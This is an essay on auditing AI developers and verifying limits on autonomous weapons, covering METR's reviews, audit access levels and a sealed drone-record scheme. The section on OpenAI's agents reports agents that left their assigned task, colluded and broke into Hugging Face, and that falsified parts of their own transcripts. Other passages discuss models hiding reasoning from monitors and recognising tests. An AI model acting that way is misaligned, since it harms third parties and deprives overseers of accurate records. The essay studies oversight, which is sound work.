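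The memorandum doesn't cancel existing contracts by itself, and in mid-June, after Trump had signed it, OpenAI still described its safety stack in the same terms as in February. If the Pentagon has since asked for changes, only it and OpenAI need to know. The exceptions go to the president's advisers, not to the public, so when a supplier with strict limits keeps its contract, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon accepts those limits or has merely tolerated them for a year.

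## METR's reviews of AI developers under restricted access

Outsiders can't check how OpenAI enforces its red lines inside the Pentagon's networks, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both let the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examine work unrelated to weapons. METR publicly described the terms, so its reviews show in unusual detail what an independent reviewer can conclude when the developer controls the access.

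METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR accepted the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning.

METR's other review followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing went outside their assigned task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps.) *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside researchers could establish about the incident.

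| | Anthropic's risk report, 2025 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | About ten weeks | Six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits |
| What METR received | The unredacted report and Anthropic's internal review of it, sample test data, written answers, staff interviews | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine researchers |
| What METR couldn't get or check | The accuracy of Anthropic's estimates of training computation | The main model, and direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
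| What the public couldn't see | Training details, the answers to METR's checklist | Training details, some figures, all but thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning |
| Developer's power over METR's text | Review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement | Right to redact anything non-public, except the general scope and terms |

### Anthropic's risk report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. The report considers nine ways in which a model could do damage on its own initiative, such as poisoning the training data of its successors. Its main argument is that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably has no stable dangerous goals.

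METR received a draft on 20 August and published its review on 28 October. Early on, it asked Anthropic to fill in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions the review would depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability and that Anthropic had told METR everything essential about the model's dangerous capabilities.

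A developer could confirm every line even if some were false, so METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. Such interviews are a sensible way to catch false answers, but METR had done only one when it published, so the fact that it noticed no substantial inconsistencies is weak evidence.

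The checklist did expose one doubtful answer. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor that text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out anything incriminating. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had no power to demand the underlying records, so its follow-up question led to a correction only because Anthropic looked again and admitted what it found.

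METR couldn't, however, directly verify Anthropic's figures on "effective compute", an estimate of how much computation went into a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic explained its method to METR and used the figures to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The figures were also among the few redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions. At METR's suggestion, the public report mentions that Anthropic shared such an estimate but omits the number, so readers have to rely on METR's assessment of figures that METR had to take on trust from Anthropic.

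Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, including whether they were reasonable and whether they affected any disagreement. METR found them small and justified, because the missing details could have helped competitors or people seeking to misuse the models. It also confirmed that the public report marks each redaction where it occurs, which readers can't verify from the public report alone.

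An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After METR and the developer revised their texts, 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained. One of the significant issues was that Opus 4 might recognise that it was being tested but not write anything about it, which would weaken the tests of its intentions. METR still considered the risk very low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that will become weaker as models improve.

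Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR understood that this review was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve its conclusions, but it called this understanding "informal". The lack of changes is reassuring in this case, but it doesn't show what would have happened if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

In comments on the review, METR wrote that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its current practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". METR's agreement therefore means Anthropic's argument holds up if the company's answers were honest.

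### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and worked together, and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The review also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it planned to prevent a repeat.

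According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also cover whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, which could take weeks or months. Starting with narrower questions was reasonable because OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, but it means METR's report is not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

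The original plan was for two days on site. METR started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more during the visit. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much that search had missed, METR used its second visit to draw a random sample of 100 messages the agents had exchanged. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of those.

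OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited METR back and supplied a much broader set of transcripts. METR traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the new set, although it couldn't find the exact action behind six of them. METR concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the agents' main message board.

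On the third visit, METR also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. It eventually found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The falsifications were small, obvious experiments, but if METR had finished after the second visit, it would have relied on the transcripts without knowing that any contained false entries.

A verifier could use the same sampling test on a weapon's engagement records. The verifier would list attacks known from other sources, such as satellite images or hospital reports, pick some at random and ask the armed force for the record of each. If many records are missing, the verifier can't tell from the rest how the weapon was generally used, even if all of those are genuine.

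METR confirmed that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The vast majority ran on one internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The agents seemed to be looking for information about how the test would be scored. METR couldn't rule out that other models had been involved to a small extent, that agents had edited the message archive before OpenAI copied it, or that subtler falsifications had gone undetected.

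METR also couldn't run the research model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant METR could only study what the agents had done, and couldn't vary the conditions to see what else they would do.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The model was made by the company under review and was one of the models under investigation. METR caught it making errors and describing other agents' behaviour too charitably. METR found no specific lie but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. It thought an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

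OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made edits in response. METR acknowledged that its concern about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. It stood by its findings, but a developer can evidently influence a reviewer who hopes to be invited again, even without a formal veto.

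METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. Both organisations published their reports on 26 August. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand and didn't vouch for it.

### How much clean documents can prove

Suppose a reviewer starts out 70% confident that a developer respects a stated limit. The reviewer then asks for the relevant documents and finds nothing wrong with them. A developer that complies would produce clean papers 95% of the time, and one that doesn't comply would still manage it 70% of the time, because it writes the papers itself. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from either review. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the developer complies is now

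$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.7} = 76\%$$

The papers have added only six percentage points. Now suppose the reviewer obtains records that a violator could keep clean only 10% of the time, such as complete logs that the developer can't edit:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 96\%$$

The compliant developer is no more likely to pass than before. The improvement comes entirely from lowering a violator's chance of passing, so a reviewer should try to reduce that chance when negotiating access.

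Asking for more papers of the same kind is an inefficient substitute for the better records. Under these assumptions, it would take eight independent sets of clean papers to match one set of those records. In practice, the same department may write all eight from the same template, in which case the eighth adds almost no evidence.

Documents are more informative when they contain a problem. In the first example, a compliant developer has a 5% chance of producing flawed papers and a violator has a 30% chance, so finding a flaw lowers the estimate from 70% to

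$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.05}{0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = 28\%$$

This is a good argument for reading documents even though clean ones prove little. But it assumes that every reader is equally able to see the flaw, which isn't always true. Boeing's outdated safety assessment looked clean to anyone who didn't know which software revision the aircraft carried.

Most of METR's evidence in 2025 was closer to the kind a developer can easily fake, because Anthropic could have written misleading answers. The interviews were an attempt to get evidence that is harder to fake, since a company that lied in writing would also need its employees to tell a matching story. In 2026, the raw transcripts would have been harder to invent, and the sampling test made it harder to leave any out. But OpenAI still extracted the data, and METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

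### How much clean tests can prove

A reviewer who can test the system doesn't have to depend on papers. Under the $3/n$ rule used for weapons trials, the reviewer needs about 30,000 independent tests without a violation to show that a model breaks a limit in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. Running that many tests is feasible for a model that answers a short question in seconds, but expensive for agents that work on a task for days.

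It is harder to make tests independent than to make many of them. If a reviewer writes 30 questions and has a program reword each one a thousand times, the model may treat all the versions of a question alike. The 30,000 tests could then provide little more evidence than 30 would, which would put the upper bound near 10%.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose 1% of real use is of a kind that the reviewer never thought of, and the model might violate the limit every time there. Even after 30,000 clean tests, the overall rate could be as high as

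$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} + 0.01 \approx 1\%$$

or about a hundred times the rate that the tests seemed to establish. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty concerns the untested 1%.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR suggested that Anthropic measure how well its models can tell tests from real use. If a model can't tell them apart even after being trained to, its good behaviour in tests is better evidence of how it will behave in real use.

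### From query access to levels of assurance

The debate over how much access an auditor needs is older than these reviews. In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models could usually do little more than send queries and read the answers, which is known as black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was too little. A model accepts so many inputs that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of them, and the results depend on which ones they choose. Without further assumptions, no finite number of good answers can guarantee that a model has no failures. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

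Casper and colleagues recommended two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine a model's internal workings and retrain it, for instance to see whether a few new examples remove a refusal. "Outside-the-box" access gives them the code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. White-box methods can provide some evidence that a failure is absent, though Casper and colleagues conceded that researchers couldn't yet thoroughly analyse large models this way.

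*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, put more value on queries. It called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because such access provides evidence about the actual system and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the earlier paper, which explains why that minimum isn't enough. But the later paper also claimed that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which doesn't hold if a model can recognise a test.

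In its 2026 investigation, METR could see far more of the agents' reasoning than an ordinary user could, but it could not even send a query to the main model. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that an auditor had "deep access" unless it lists what the auditor could see and do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and attention to the whole organisation as well as its models. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

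The paper counts METR's 2025 review among the first audits at level 1, the lowest level, which it considers the peak of current practice. Three of the paper's listed authors were from METR, but the low rating suggests they did not oversell the review. On the scale used in Europe's drone rules, such a review would fall between the medium and high grades of proof. A third party has examined the evidence, as the high grade requires, but has no authority to demand more evidence or withhold approval.

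Brundage and colleagues also warned that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, and a competitor who learns how a company trains its models can save years of research. Even the critics of black-box audits accept that leaks could harm the public.

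METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had traced an unexplained surge in model usage to a researcher's compromised personal machine and a stolen key to a partner company's models. METR and an outside security consultant found no further compromise. The thief could use a model but apparently didn't obtain a copy of one. Since the theft of a model itself would be much harder to recover from, the incident supports giving auditors access to models without giving them copies.

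Casper and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. Auditors can run their tests through an interface that never releases the model. They can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities, and sign agreements with penalties for disclosing secrets. Casper and colleagues also noted that developers already trust employees with the same secrets, even though competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

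METR's visits to OpenAI were close to the secure-room model, and the drawback was that METR could no longer go back to the transcripts when it continued working on the report after leaving. In one case, it reported that an agent had apparently decided to sacrifice its own task, but it couldn't confirm that the agent had done so. In another, it had found many similar examples but hadn't collected them before it left. Letting reviewers return for a day after drafting would fix much of this without any data leaving the building.

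The need for secrecy explains why OpenAI withheld details of how it trained the research model, but it's a weaker reason to let a developer edit the reviewer's conclusions or keep the terms of access secret. METR could publish the terms of its access in both reviews, so outsiders can judge how far to rely on its findings.

### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

In September 2026, several developers promised to give outsiders more regular access. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for embedded evaluators, third parties who work inside a developer. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary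 and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit.

No embedded evaluator appears to have published findings under these commitments by early October, but it is too early to count that as a failure. An evaluator who stays for months could avoid some of the problems METR had, such as having to leave before checking a quotation. But a longer stay doesn't determine who chooses the evaluators, whether they can examine any record they ask for, or whether they can publish a conclusion the company dislikes.

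The public results so far come from earlier, separate arrangements. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, one for each version of the report. For the second review, Anthropic showed METR five passages redacted from the public text and answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's claims about the risks of automating AI research. Both pairs of reviews explain how the second version differs from the first.

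The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve its industry-level text. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but cautioned that the pilot behind the report "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Brundage and colleagues found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly include deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, while the code of practice under the EU's AI Act includes both fully. They compared which risks the rules mention, which doesn't establish that an outside auditor has a right to check them.

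The paper's most relevant proposal for military use is to include audit requirements in government purchasing, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as defence. The Pentagon could make an independent audit a condition of buying a model. But the auditor would need the Pentagon's cooperation as well as the developer's, because the records of how soldiers use the model are on the Pentagon's networks.

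## A proposal to seal a record of every decision to fire

An auditor of military AI would need records that only the armed force holds. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that the armed force keep these records in a form that would expose any later change. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts who want limits on military robots. No state appears to have adopted the scheme.

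The proposal is meant for a treaty under which a person has to select each target and order each attack. Gubrud and Altmann saw almost no way to verify this from a weapon's software, so inspectors would instead check individual attacks afterwards. Altmann added in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that even if inspectors read the control program and found nothing wrong, the owner could quickly upload a different version.

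### How the seal works

The engagement record covers the moments up to and including the operator's commands to select the target and to fire. It contains whatever was on the operator's screen, a camera view of the operator's hands and the console, the commands the console received, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could be stored on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work. The state keeps the whole record.

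The inspectors get only a hash of the video. A hash is a short code computed from a file of any length, and nobody can reconstruct the video from it. The same file always gives the same code, but the slightest change gives a completely different one. With a widely used hash function called SHA-256, "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit in a computer's memory.

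A SHA-256 code has 256 bits, so the chance that an altered record happens to have the same code as the original is

$$2^{-256} \approx 10^{-77}$$

A forger who tried a trillion altered versions of a record every second for a year would still have almost no chance of finding one that matched the original's hash. Researchers have broken some older hash functions, so a treaty would need a way to replace the one it starts with.

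A recorder on the console stores the hash with the time of the command to fire. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public, unlike those of a black box. The console's glass box sends the hash and the time by radio to a second glass box on the weapon. The second box detects the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun and stores the time of the shot and a hash of the weapon's own data.

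Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and are properly installed, and copy the codes. If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack, the organisation asks the state for the full record of that attack. It then recomputes the hash and compares it with the copied code.

### One attack, with times

Suppose an operator uses a remotely controlled drone to attack a lorry.

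| Time | Event | Stored in the glass boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02:10 | The lorry appears on the console | Nothing yet |
| 14:02:31 | The operator selects it with the cursor | Nothing yet |
| 14:02:38 | The operator gives the command to fire | Console: hash of the record, 14:02:38 |
| 14:02:39 | The console's code reaches the drone | Drone: copy of the console's code |
| 14:02:40 | The missile leaves the drone | Drone: hash of its own data, 14:02:40 |

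Three weeks later, inspectors copy the codes from both boxes. Five months later, villagers say that the vehicle was a bus and that no human chose it. The organisation requests the record, and its hash matches the code the inspectors copied. The inspectors can now watch what the operator saw, and they know that nobody has edited the record since the attack. The times are in the right order, and the drone's copy of the code shows that the drone was in contact with that console.

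If the state had replaced the bus in the video with a lorry before handing over the file, the hash wouldn't match. The inspectors would know the file had changed, but they couldn't recover the original from the hash. If the drone's box had recorded the shot at 14:02:36, the command at 14:02:38 couldn't have caused it.

| Finding | What it suggests | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
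| The hash doesn't match | Someone altered the record | A damaged file |
| The shot came before the command | The weapon fired by itself, or on a command from elsewhere | The two clocks disagreed |
| A shot has no console code | No registered console ordered it | The radio link or a recorder failed |
| A console code has no shot | Someone removed evidence from the weapon | The weapon misfired or never came back |

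The clocks need more attention than either paper gives them. In the example, only two seconds separate the command from the shot. If the drone's clock were three seconds slow, its box would record the shot at 14:02:37, and a drone that had waited for the command would appear to have fired a second before it.

Someone who stole the organisation's database would see from the times stored with the hashes how often a force attacks and at what hours. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes themselves. Collecting the hashes late would reduce the harm.

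Gubrud and Altmann also want the state to be able to reveal only selected details of an attack to an inquiry. A single hash of the whole record doesn't allow this, because blurring one face changes the hash. The recorder would have to hash the record in small pieces, so the state could disclose some and withhold others. This is a standard technique, but it would let the state choose which pieces the inquiry sees.

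### Cases that would strain the scheme

An operator who approves every target the software proposes would still produce a flawless set of codes. The recorded times might reveal the blanket approval, since forty commands in five minutes leave an average of 7.5 seconds per target. Altmann lists suspiciously fast reactions as a sign of a breach, along with a swarm that splits into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control.

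The full record also shows whether the operator had enough information to decide. Under the proposed treaty, a commander who can't tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment" must hold fire. An operator who fired after seeing only a symbol that the software had labelled hostile would therefore break the rule, even after a minute's thought. But if the screen showed a clear picture, the record can't establish whether the operator thought about it.

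A record that was false when sealed is harder to catch than one altered later, because the hash shows only that nobody changed the record after sealing. A state could let software choose the target and fire while feeding the recorder a staged video of an operator's hands. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and aimed only to make the evidence hard to forge. A forger would have to produce a convincing fake within seconds of each attack, with screen images that match the real target. That was a serious obstacle in 2013, but software can now generate realistic video. Inspectors would have to compare the record with evidence the state doesn't control, such as satellite images or witnesses' photographs.

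The treaty would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but a state could keep some off the list, and those weapons would leave no codes. Inspectors might notice if witnesses reported a drone attack at 03:15 and no state had a code for that time, but each side could then blame the other, or an armed group outside the treaty. Altmann wants states to exchange photographs and dimensions of their weapons, and to accept observers at exercises and inspections of bases. These measures should work for large drones that need a hangar, but a quadcopter that fits in a rucksack is easier to hide. This seems to be the scheme's biggest weakness, because a state could follow every rule with its registered weapons and carry out illegal attacks with unregistered ones.

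If an enemy shoots down the drone after it fires, the second recorder is lost. The console's code still shows that the box sealed a command, but there is no independent record of when the drone fired. A weapon that explodes on its target always destroys its own recorder. Altmann proposed that such a weapon send its data to the control station before it strikes, and that the station compute both hashes. The second hash is then a weaker check on the first, because equipment at the same station produces both. Still, a genuine record of this kind could have settled whether an operator chose the targets of the Kargu-2 drones in Libya.

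The radio link can also fail between the command and the arrival of the code. The weapon might then obey a genuine command and leave the same trace as a weapon that acted alone. Designers could prevent this by making the weapon wait for the code before firing, but neither paper includes this requirement. If the link fails before the operator gives the command, the treaty forbids the weapon to attack. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because enemies jam radio links, so this rule hinders them most, and they are most tempted to break it, when their links are jammed.

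Finally, a state may refuse to hand over a record. The codes prevent it from claiming that it never made one, but it can still say that the file was lost. This could be true, since the data recorders in one Patriot battalion in 2003 had reportedly all broken down. Gubrud and Altmann propose consultations, inquiries and, if the concern is serious enough, a complaint to the UN Security Council, though a permanent member could veto any action against itself.

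Altmann expects states to cooperate because they will want to show that they comply. The organisation would make this easier by waiting until the data no longer mattered to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much longer than a year. In a long war, year-old footage may still be sensitive if it shows how well a sensor works.

### Altmann's case that verification is possible

Altmann returned to the scheme in 2024 because the debate on autonomous weapons had paid little attention to verification. One exception was the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for technical means to verify it. Altmann warned that governments have sometimes used the claim that arms control can't be verified as a pretext when they didn't want to oppose it openly.

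He considers the technical hurdle small. Armed forces already routinely record their remote-control attacks, and hashing software is widely used, so they would only have to add the glass boxes and a way to read them. He expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons. This is plausible for a large drone that flies hundreds of missions, but less so for a cheap one that flies once.

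The codes themselves take up very little space. If each code and its time need 40 bytes and each attack produces two, a million attacks produce

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 2 \times 40 \text{ bytes} = 80 \text{ megabytes}$$

which fits easily on a phone. Examining the full records would take far more work, so inspectors could open only a few.

In 2013 Altmann and Gubrud wanted the organisation to request records when it had grounds for suspicion. Altmann improved on this in 2024 by also allowing random selection. If software alone decided 1% of a force's recorded attacks and inspectors opened 300 records at random, the chance of finding at least one of these illegal attacks in the sample would be about 95%, by the same calculation as for weapons trials. However, a good forgery could keep the inspectors from recognising the attack as illegal, and the sample would never include attacks with unregistered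 weapons.

Altmann's argument supports a narrower claim than his title suggests. The scheme can show that a state hasn't altered a sealed record, but not that the state sealed a record of every attack or that the records were genuine. He acknowledges that researchers still have to study cheating systematically, work out the rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and test the equipment. He suggests starting with simulations, then running trials with governments, modeled on earlier exercises in verifying nuclear disarmament. He considers political will the main problem.

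Most newer technical work takes other approaches. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems and tying each one cryptographically to a legal document that software evaluates each time the system acts. Its definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons, and it discusses treating a mission plan as such a document. This could help stop a forbidden act, whereas a sealed record only helps prove it later. But the proposal is mainly about who is legally responsible for an AI system, and it isn't designed to let one state check another. The paper lists defence use and participants outside the framework among the proposal's limits.

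### Treaties with inspectors and treaties without

Some weapons bans have no compliance measures. Gubrud and Altmann give the examples of expanding bullets, fragments that X-rays can't detect, and blinding lasers, and note that states regularly respect these bans anyway. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require states to report on the banned weapons they are eliminating, and contain procedures for investigating suspected breaches. An independent monitor run by non-governmental organisations also tracks compliance with both treaties. The ban on chemical weapons has a permanent international organisation with its own inspectors.

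Gubrud and Altmann thought the checks a treaty needs depend partly on how useful the banned weapon is and how hard it is to distinguish from a permitted one. By both measures, a ban on autonomous weapons needs strong checks. An army that gives them up may lose a fight against one that doesn't, and a crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. A ban on blinding enemies needs less checking, because an army gives up little by complying and a blinded soldier is evidence of a breach.

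A ban without inspectors could still be useful, because it would establish a norm and give soldiers a legal reason to refuse an order. Gubrud and Altmann wanted states to first declare that they would forgo fully autonomous weapons, and to add more detailed limits later. But without inspectors, an outsider checking whether a particular state was respecting the ban would be no better off than the UN investigators in Libya.

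### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began in Geneva in 2014. In 2019 the states' expert group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. But the group couldn't agree whether to seek a treaty (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

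The group agreed on a set of "elements of an instrument" in September 2026. Treaty supporters hoped the convention's review conference, which opened on 16 November, would open negotiations based on them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Khaama Press reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument but couldn't get consensus.

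Early on 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the states settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The number of countries counted as supporting a treaty depends on the question. Around 100 favoured binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 that had expressed support for moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, though an instrument need not be binding.

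The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the treaty proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that Russia had drawn out the talks, and that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because humanitarian law already applies and autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It also wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States has also argued that existing law is enough.

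Austria replied at the same meeting that another mandate for discussion wouldn't resolve the remaining disputes. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the November outcome a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, described it as a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. Both descriptions are fair, because the states have agreed for the first time to write something, but those that oppose a treaty can still prevent the text from becoming one.

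### What the negotiating text contains on verification

The expert group's draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), has no provision for outside verification and doesn't mention inspectors, a treaty organisation or engagement records. Under the draft, states should conduct legal reviews of their weapons and are encouraged to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. They must also have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the law, so each state would investigate itself and have no duty to show anyone the result.

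A July 2026 draft came slightly closer by requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes. The traceability requirement might have given states a reason to keep the kind of record that Gubrud and Altmann want, though not to disclose it. The version adopted in September dropped all four requirements, and Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes that weakened the text.

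The group's chair also shortened one of the last paragraphs so that it would not interfere "in internal matters", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He didn't say what the paragraph was about, but the last paragraph of the December draft covered internal investigations. If that is the paragraph he shortened, even the duty of states to investigate themselves became less specific.

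He had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing, because some delegations wouldn't accept the word "shall", which implies a treaty obligation, and "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Without a limit on making or owning autonomous weapons, inspectors would have nothing to look for in a factory or a depot. They could only check how armed forces use the weapons, and for that they would need records.

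Even if the December draft became binding, the 2013 scheme wouldn't fit it exactly. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. A commander could comply without anyone ordering each attack, by sending out a munition that chooses its own targets within those limits.

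A modified scheme could check that kind of rule. Suppose the commander limits a munition to two hours, a 10-kilometre square and three attacks. The console seals these limits at 09:00, before the launch, and the weapon's recorder seals its position and the time of each attack. When inspectors opened the records, they would see a fourth attack, or one at 11:07, as a breach. They would learn less about whether a target was lawful than from an operator's screen, because no operator looked at the target.

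States could try sealed records without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggested using them as a voluntary confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary that holds the codes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic. A state accused of letting a drone choose its own target could release the video and have the intermediary check it. If the state released only the recordings that cleared it, outsiders would have to judge it by the requests for recordings that it refused.
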